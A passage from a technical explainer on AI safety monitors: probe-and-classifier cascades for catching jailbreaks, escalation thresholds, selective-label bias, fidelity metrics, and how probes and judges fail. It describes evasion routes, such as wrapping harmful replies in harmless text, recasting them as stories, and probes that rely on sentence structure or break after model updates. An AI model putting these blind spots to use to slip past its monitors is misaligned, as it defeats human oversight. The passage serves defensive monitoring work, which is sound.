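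The final system replaces this screen with a linear probe on the activations of all the monitored model's layers. The probe takes almost no compute to run. Cunningham and colleagues trained it on graded probabilities (soft labels) from a larger classifier, which they had made by fine-tuning a version of Claude Sonnet 4. The original yes-or-no labels worked about as well in this case.

When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The system then combines both log-odds scores:

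final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

If the probe gives a score of 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is −0.7, which corresponds to a probability of 33%. The classifier's score can outweigh the probe's, but both affect the final score.

The combination works because the two models make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the Haiku classifier's ranking was closer to another text classifier's than to the probe's. The probe alone almost matched the Haiku classifier, and the two together did substantially better than either. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for combining them on the test data, which may exaggerate the gain, though equal weights were nearly as good. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, but this matters less when it is used as a screen.

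Anthropic ran the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. At those rates, the probe would escalate about 550,000 of every 10 million exchanges, and the system would flag about 5,000 for refusal.

The paper's fortyfold reduction in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, the most compute-intensive of the four systems. The reduction is about 29-fold relative to the older separate classifiers and eightfold relative to the cascade of two classifiers. The fortyfold figure also includes a threefold reduction from the updated classifier, so the cascade and the probe account for a factor of about 14.

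The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported for the original Constitutional Classifiers. The drop is about a third when measured against the separate classifiers in the newer comparison, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%. The cascade without a probe refused slightly less than the final system.

The attack results favour the final system, but one vulnerability is too few to rank it reliably. If it were no more robust than the cascade of two classifiers, testers making 198,000 attempts would still find one vulnerability or none about 48% of the time. The tests also covered different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between tests. In the final test, which took an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in the required detail.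 Nobody in the reward programme found one for the cascade of two classifiers either, but experts outside the programme did.

OpenAI likewise added activation classifiers to its safeguards against cyber abuse with GPT-5.6.

### The most suspicious cases or the most uncertain

Anthropic's probe escalates every exchange that scores above a threshold. The alternative is to escalate only cases with uncertain scores and use the monitor's verdict for the rest, including those that look most harmful. Kramár and colleagues did this for Gemini. Their probe cleared cases that scored below one threshold, flagged those above a second, and escalated those in between. McKenzie and colleagues escalated the cases nearest the median score.

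An invented example shows how these rules work when harm is rare. A screen has sorted 10 million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, into three groups:

| Screen's score | Exchanges | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| High | 499,000 | 45 | 0.009% |
| Everything else | 9,500,000 | 5 | 0.00005% |

If the monitor escalates the two upper groups, the judge sees 5% of traffic and 95% of the harmful exchanges. If it instead escalated the 5% of exchanges nearest the median, the judge would see 500,000 exchanges from the bottom group, containing about 0.25 harmful exchanges on average.

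The developer could instead define uncertainty as closeness to a probability of 50%. If the probabilities are calibrated for real traffic, even the very high group averages only 5%. As long as no exchange scores above 50%, the most uncertain exchanges are also the most suspicious, so the two rules select the same cases. They select different cases if the developer forgets to correct the scores for a balanced training set. The high group's true rate of about 1 in 11,000 corresponds to an uncorrected score of about 0.90, so a screen that escalated only scores between 0.2 and 0.8 would flag such exchanges without consulting the judge.

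Letting the screen decide the most suspicious cases also barely reduces the judge's work. In the example, flagging the very high group without review would remove 1,000 of the judge's 500,000 cases (0.2%) and would wrongly flag 950 harmless exchanges. For rare harms, a developer should therefore normally escalate every case above one threshold. Escalating only an uncertain band is more useful when harmful cases are common and nearly all of the highest-scoring cases are harmful.

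The costs of errors suggest where to put the threshold. Let p be the probability that an exchange is harmful, M the cost of a miss, F the cost of a false alarm and f₂ the judge's false-positive rate. An exchange that would otherwise pass is worth escalating when

p·r₂·M > c₂ + (1 − p)·f₂·F.

Suppose a miss again costs $50,000, a false alarm $5, and a call to the judge one cent. If the judge has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold for calling it is about one in 750,000. The high group is far above that threshold, while the bottom group, with one harmful exchange in 1.9 million, is below it on average.

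A developer who can't quantify the harm of a miss can base the threshold on how many cases the judge can handle. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of web attacks, sets a benign budget, which is the share of harmless traffic that may be sent to the slower model. With a budget of 5%, the threshold is the score that 5% of recent harmless exchanges exceed. The faster model can close a request, report it as an attack or escalate it, and escalation is the useful outcome for attacks it doesn't recognize.

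However, the monitor may give an unfamiliar attack a low score with no sign of uncertainty. A developer could use part of the budget for exchanges that are unlike anything in the training data, whatever their score.

A third approach is to train a separate model to choose which cases to pass back. In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a router to recognize the hard cases that need a larger guard model. On several benchmarks, it gave a better balance of accuracy and compute than the methods they compared it with. Such a router would be harder to train for rare harms, because its most valuable training examples are harmful exchanges that the small model misses and the large one catches. In the example above, there are at most five of these in 10 million exchanges.

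### Training on the cases that come back

The developer can use the judge's verdict on each escalated exchange as a new training label. Harmful exchanges make up a much larger share of escalated traffic than of a random sample, 19 times larger in the example. Escalated traffic also includes the harmless exchanges that are hardest for the screen to classify.

OpenAI used this approach before language-model judges became common. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that only 0.04% of sampled prompts involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. They chose some exchanges for human labelling at random, some from those the classifier scored above a threshold, and some from those it scored nearest 0.5. For rare categories, this mix found up to 22 times as many harmful examples as random sampling and improved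 the classifier's performance up to tenfold.

They kept the random sample so that part of the data would still resemble real traffic. Without one, a developer has a *selective labels* problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) gives the example of a university that learns how well applicants do only if it admits them. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains a related problem in medicine, *verification bias*, which arises when only selected patients get the definitive test.

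If a cascade labels only escalated exchanges, every known harmful exchange is one that the screen caught, so the screen's recall will appear to be 100% regardless of its true value. Other measures can be too low. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulates a case in which examples close to a model's decision boundary are more likely to have labels. These are the hardest examples, so a test on them alone would tend to make the model look worse than it is. A developer who escalates uncertain cases creates the same kind of test set.

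Retraining can make the bias worse. Suppose the screen gives low scores to a new kind of attack. None of these attacks reaches the judge, so none is labeled harmful. If the developer then uses unescalated traffic as harmless examples, the next screen will learn to score the attack even lower. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes the reverse problem in fraud detection. A bank that blocks a new account never learns whether the applicant was a fraudster, so the model's false alarms are labeled as fraud in the next model's training data.

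Reweighting the labels, as in importance sampling, can't fix this alone, because it can't account for cases that had no chance of being labelled. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the model has all the information that influenced which cases were labelled.

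The correction is harder still when reviewers use privileged information to choose which cases to label. Suppose 1,000 exchanges look identical to the monitor and ten are harmful. Reviewers label only the 20 that led to a complaint, and these include all ten. The monitor then learns to predict a 50% probability of harm for a group whose true rate is 1%. Weights based on the monitor's features can't correct this, because the labelled and unlabelled exchanges have the same features.

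The developer therefore has to send the judge a random sample of the exchanges that the screen would have passed, and record the probability of choosing each one. If the sampling rate is q, the screen must miss about 3/q harmful exchanges before the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one. At a rate of 0.1%, that is about 3,000 misses. At 5%, the rate OpenAI uses for traffic its probes don't flag, it is only about 60, but sampling that much would raise the cost of the example cascade from 5.1% to nearly 10% of the cost of judging everything. A small random sample can reveal an attack that has become widespread, but it will probably miss one that only a few people use.

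*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) builds random checks into the escalation rule. Its algorithm, designed to check reasoning models' answers, always sends uncertain cases to the expensive verifier. With a set probability, it also sends answers that the cheap check would accept or reject. It uses the results to adjust its acceptance and rejection thresholds over time, aiming to keep wrong acceptances and wrong rejections below limits that the user chooses. The method makes no assumptions about incoming questions, which would be useful for a monitor whose traffic keeps changing.

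## How is a monitor's fidelity tested, and what have tests found?

When a developer sends the evaluator a random sample of traffic, each exchange in the sample gets two verdicts, one from the monitor and one from the evaluator. Comparing them measures the student's fidelity to its teacher, but not how often either is right. With yes-or-no verdicts, there are four possibilities:

| | Student agrees with the teacher | Student disagrees |
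|---|---|---|
| Teacher is right | Both are right | The student makes its own mistake |
| Teacher is wrong | The student copies the mistake | The student is right |

If the teacher is wrong on a fraction t of cases and the student disagrees with it on a fraction d, the student's error rate can be anywhere from |t − d| to t + d. For example, a student that disagrees 6% of the time with a teacher that is wrong 8% of the time could have an error rate anywhere from 2% to 14%.

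Reviewers can find out whether the teacher or the student is more accurate by labelling only the exchanges where the two disagree, since on the rest both are right or both are wrong. Suppose the teacher and student disagree on 400 of 20,000 exchanges, and reviewers side with the teacher on 325 and with the student on 75. The student then makes 250 more mistakes than the teacher. The reviewers haven't checked the other 19,600 exchanges, which may contain any number of mistakes that both make.

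### Measures for rare harm

When the evaluator flags few exchanges, overall agreement with it can favour a useless monitor. If the evaluator would flag 1,000 of 10 million exchanges, a monitor that never raises an alarm agrees with it 99.99% of the time. A monitor that catches 900 of those 1,000 and flags 5,000 others agrees 99.95% of the time.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

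κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is what two raters would reach if each flagged at random but at its own rate. The silent monitor has a kappa of 0 and the other monitor 0.26. Correcting for chance can also matter when harm is common. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) compared GPT-5-Nano's safety verdicts with human labels on two datasets. Raw agreement was slightly higher on WildGuardMix (93.0%) than on PKU-SafeRLHF (91.9%), but kappa was lower (0.77 compared with 0.84). From these figures, chance agreement would be about 70% on WildGuardMix and 50% on PKU-SafeRLHF.

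Kappa still counts a missed bioweapon recipe the same as a missed insult. A more informative measure is the student's recall on the cases the evaluator flags, broken down by severity. In this invented example, overall recall looks good:

| Evaluator's rating | Flagged by the evaluator | Also flagged by the student | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| Serious | 90 | 63 | 70% |
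| Severe | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 920 | 92% |

Ten severe cases are too few for a precise estimate, so a tester would need to add more. The tester should also report how often the student flags exchanges that the evaluator passes.

*Rank correlation* measures whether the student orders cases by severity as the evaluator does. The usual version, Spearman's, is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

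where n is the number of cases and dᵢ is the difference between the student's and the evaluator's rank for case i (the formula assumes no ties). It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The tester should calculate it within the flagged set, because over all traffic it would mostly reflect the order of harmless exchanges. Even then it can hide a serious failure. If a student puts the most severe of 100 flagged cases last and orders the other 99 perfectly, ρ is still 0.94.

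To check whether a monitor has learned a particular distinction, testers use near-miss pairs, which are two exchanges that differ only in the detail that decides the verdict. They count the pairs in which the monitor matches the evaluator's verdict on both exchanges. For example, if each pair has one authorized and one unauthorized request for a server scan, a monitor that flags every such request matches the evaluator on half the exchanges but gets no pair fully right.

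### Students that could match their teachers but don't

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021), an early systematic study of fidelity, used image classifiers. The student often had the same architecture as its teacher, and so had the capacity to copy it perfectly. On handwritten digits, a small network agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, a larger network agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on less than 80%, even with extra synthetic training images. When the teacher was a group of five networks, the best student agreed with it on about 86%.

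Stanton and colleagues tested several explanations. Using a larger student or a different architecture made little difference, and more varied training data helped slightly. They found that the main cause was *optimization*, the step-by-step search for good weights during training. In a simplified test, the student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of the images it had trained on. About 17 times as much training raised this to 83%.

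The researchers then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's own. When 25% or less of the mixture came from the teacher, the trained student still matched the teacher poorly. At 37.5%, agreement rose to nearly 100%. The student could therefore match the teacher almost perfectly, but ordinary training didn't find the weights to do it.

This can also make a student lose a distinction, and a developer can check for it by measuring agreement on the training examples. It shouldn't affect the simplest activation probes, because fitting a linear probe to a judge's probabilities is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in an inferior solution. Fine-tuned text classifiers and probes with several layers have no such guarantee.

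Higher fidelity didn't always make the student more accurate. When the student and teacher had the same architecture, the student could outperform its teacher, and matching the teacher more closely lowered the student's accuracy. When the teacher was a group of networks, students that matched it more closely tended to be more accurate, and the closest match was always the best calibrated.

As a control, Stanton and colleagues also trained a second student on a different teacher and measured how often it agreed with the first teacher. Its agreement was often nearly as high as that of the first teacher's own student, because accurate models agree wherever they are right. A developer could run the same control by distilling a second monitor from another judge. If it agrees with the first judge as often as that judge's own monitor does, the agreement comes from a general ability to recognize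 harm rather than from faithful copying.

### Do probes learn harm or its usual wording?

A probe can also match its labels for the wrong reasons. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven language models to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from their training datasets, but they caught between 0% and 43% of harmful prompts from two other datasets. They correctly classified 79% to 95% of harmless prompts from a new source, so they failed mainly by missing harmful prompts.

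Wang and colleagues ran three further tests to find out what the probes had learned:

- They trained a classifier that only counts words and short phrases. On familiar datasets, its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%.
- They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o rephrased the same prompts with a different structure, the probes passed 83% to 100% of them.
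- They tried harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80%.

The word-counting result shows only that the original test was easy. The replaced and rephrased prompts are stronger evidence, because the verdicts changed with the sentence structure even though the prompts stayed harmless. The monitored models did have the relevant knowledge, since three of them were at least 96.5% accurate on each of four datasets when asked directly whether prompts were safe.

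The training data probably explain much of this. Each probe was trained on one harmless and one harmful dataset, with at most 500 prompts from each, so it could classify every training example correctly by detecting the dataset's style. Adding harmless prompts in the style of the harmful ones would have penalized reliance on style. Wang and colleagues also measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, which can fall sharply even when the scores still rank prompts fairly well. This happened to Li and Xue's probe before they retuned its threshold.

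Probes trained on more varied data generalize better but still lose accuracy on datasets they weren't trained on. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts, and repeatedly trained probes on all but one dataset and tested them on the one left out. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.912 on the left-out datasets, compared with 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets. Across four models, the gap was 8 to 16.5 points.

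Fomin then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features that ideally each represent one concept. Between 28% and 44% of the features with the most influence on the verdict depended on particular datasets being in the training data. Standard remedies, including reweighting the examples, did not close the gap. Although the probes depended partly on surface patterns, they still did better than Llama Guard and a prompted Llama judge, at equal false-alarm rates, on attacks against agents and attacks hidden in outside documents.

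*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, October 2026) is a partial reply to Wang and colleagues. David and Fomin added a short instruction after the user's message asking the model to classify the message, then read the activation at the end of the instruction. On datasets left out of training, this raised average AUROC by 3.8 points for Llama and 3.2 for Gemma. Qwen gained only 0.6, possibly because its probe was already close to the maximum.

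The instruction worked about as well with the meaningless labels A and B as with "malicious" and "benign". For ranking, asking for a classification therefore seems to matter more than naming what to look for, although naming it helped at a strict false-positive rate. David and Fomin don't claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself. They also note that Fomin's earlier work did not find that dataset shortcuts cause probes to do worse on new datasets, so the cause is still unclear.

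### How reliable are the evaluators?

High fidelity is worth less when the evaluator makes many mistakes. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four safety judges on 100 replies, half of them harmful. A language model rewrote the replies in other styles, and human verdicts on the new versions matched the original labels at least 99% of the time. When the replies read like stories, the judges' miss rates changed:

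| Judge | Original replies missed | Story versions missed |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% |

WildGuard's increase amounts to only five of the 50 harmful replies. Deliberate attacks had much larger effects. WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original replies, but it missed every harmful one when Eiras and colleagues added harmless text before and after each reply. If users try such attacks in the traffic a developer uses for training, the student will learn the judge's mistakes.

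*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests automated judges on replies to jailbreak attempts. People rated 6,642 replies that one judge had flagged. By the paper's counts, 1,437 were harmful and 5,205 were not, so about 22% of that judge's flags were correct (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies). On a balanced selection from these replies, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

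This overstates how often judges are wrong on ordinary traffic, because every harmless reply in the test was one that a first judge had wrongly flagged. But a cascade also sends its expensive evaluator cases that another model has flagged. The study couldn't measure what the first judge missed, because nobody labelled the replies it passed.

Judges also disagree with one another. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) used seven judges to label training data and measured how much they agreed using Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Kappa was 0.23 on all the data and 0.81 on the subset with high-confidence labels.

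*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) tests a safety patch for language models. Its three judges gave the same label to only 22.4% of 275,966 items. For some models, the choice of judge determined whether the patch appeared to improve or reduce safety. A monitor's measured fidelity could likewise depend heavily on the choice of judge.

A judge may also fail to use its privileged information. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges with new context and altered definitions of safety. The judges could learn from new information but seldom changed a verdict when the context or definition conflicted with their prior standard of safety. If a judge ignores the developer's policy, a monitor that imitates it perfectly will apply the judge's standards instead of the developer's.

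Recent judges can do well on less adversarial material. *DailySafe* (2026), a test of safety in everyday conversations with images, found that Claude Opus 5.5 matched people's safety decisions on 269 of 300 conversations, or 89.7%. This figure measures overall agreement, so it doesn't show how many of the 31 disagreements were harms the model missed.

Human disagreement limits how well any judge can score, so a developer can't expect a student to reproduce severity ratings more consistently than experts do. On 80 examples in *Chain of Risk* (2026), people's severity ratings of final replies correlated at 0.78 with one another and at 0.82 with judges' ratings. *MUSE* (2026) reports kappas for two ways of separating safe from unsafe. With one, judge and human agreed slightly better than two humans did (0.61 versus 0.56), and with the other they agreed less well (0.57 versus 0.69).

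### When the traffic or the model changes

Li and Xue's study comes closest to comparing a distilled monitor with its own judge on fresh data. Their probe matched its judge, a guard model, much less closely on English prompts than on familiar Chinese ones. They retuned the trigger settings for each dataset, so a badly placed threshold doesn't explain the drop.

Updates to the monitored model can also make a probe less accurate. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them unchanged to updated versions of those models. Some updates used *quantization*, which stores a model's weights or activations with less precision so that it takes fewer resources to run. Others lightly fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests or remove personal information. The tests covered 2,520 combinations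 of model, probe, layer and update.

| Update | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 1–3% of cases | None |
| Fine-tuning | 43% | 14% |
| Fine-tuning on a quantized model | 54% | 14% |

Probes for personal information most often had a large drop, in 57% of cases, compared with 36% for harmful prompts and 8% for telling unsafe requests from similar safe ones. A small drop in AUROC could also accompany a larger loss of recall at low false-positive rates, where it matters most. For harmful prompts, the median AUROC fell by only 0.024 across all updates, but the median recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by ten points. This recall figure is rough because a test set with about 150 harmless prompts allows only one or two false alarms at that rate.

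Retraining a probe on the updated model recovered about 98% of the lost AUROC in a typical case. The model therefore still represented the distinction, but in a different direction from the one the old probe used. Duan also found a repair that requires no labels. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models, learns a mapping from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. In a smaller test, this recovered at least half the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70 in all 111 cases that needed repair.

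*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) confirms that fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests damages ordinary probes much more than quantization does. Its alternative probes represent each activation by its similarity to the activations of reference examples. On Qwen2.5-7B, these probes lost only 0.1 to 1.2 points on average after the updates.

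Both studies of model updates used small open models. They also used dataset labels, so they measured lost accuracy rather than lost agreement with a judge. None of the studies described here compares a distilled monitor with its own judge on real traffic before and after an update.

### A test protocol

A developer can combine these methods into one test.

1. Fix the evaluator's version, prompt and policy, then run it twice on several hundred exchanges. Some judges give different verdicts on different runs, and a student can't be expected to match a judge much better than the judge matches itself.

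2. Draw a *stratified sample*, which takes a set number of exchanges from each range of the monitor's scores, including the lowest. Add known severe cases as a separate group. Weight the results as in importance sampling, because raw agreement in such a sample doesn't represent agreement on all traffic, as *MUSE* points out.

3. Have the evaluator judge the whole sample with all the information it would normally have. Calculate the student's recall by severity, its extra alarms and its rank correlation within the flagged set.

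4. Give people the disagreements, mixed with a random selection of the agreements so that shared mistakes can come to light. The reviewers should not know what either model decided. They should first judge each exchange from what the monitor could see, then again with the logs or other evidence. If experts change their verdict only when they see the logs, the monitor's features are probably inadequate.

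5. Test on shifted data. Leave whole sources out of training, rewrite harmful exchanges in new styles, and replace harmful content without changing the sentence structure. Include near-miss pairs, and have people check that every rewritten exchange has the right label.

6. Run the same tests on a word-counting classifier and on a student of a different judge. If the monitor does no better than the word counter on shifted data, it may have learned little more than vocabulary.

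7. Repeat the test at regular intervals and whenever the judge, the policy or the monitored model changes. Any fine-tuning of the monitored model should trigger a new test of its probes. Duan could partly predict which probes an update would damage, which helps a developer with many probes decide which to test first.

Each repetition of the test should use both a stored set of exchanges and a fresh sample of traffic. If the probe's recall falls on the stored exchanges after the monitored model is updated, the update is probably the cause. If recall falls only on the fresh sample, the traffic has probably changed, and the developer needs new training examples.
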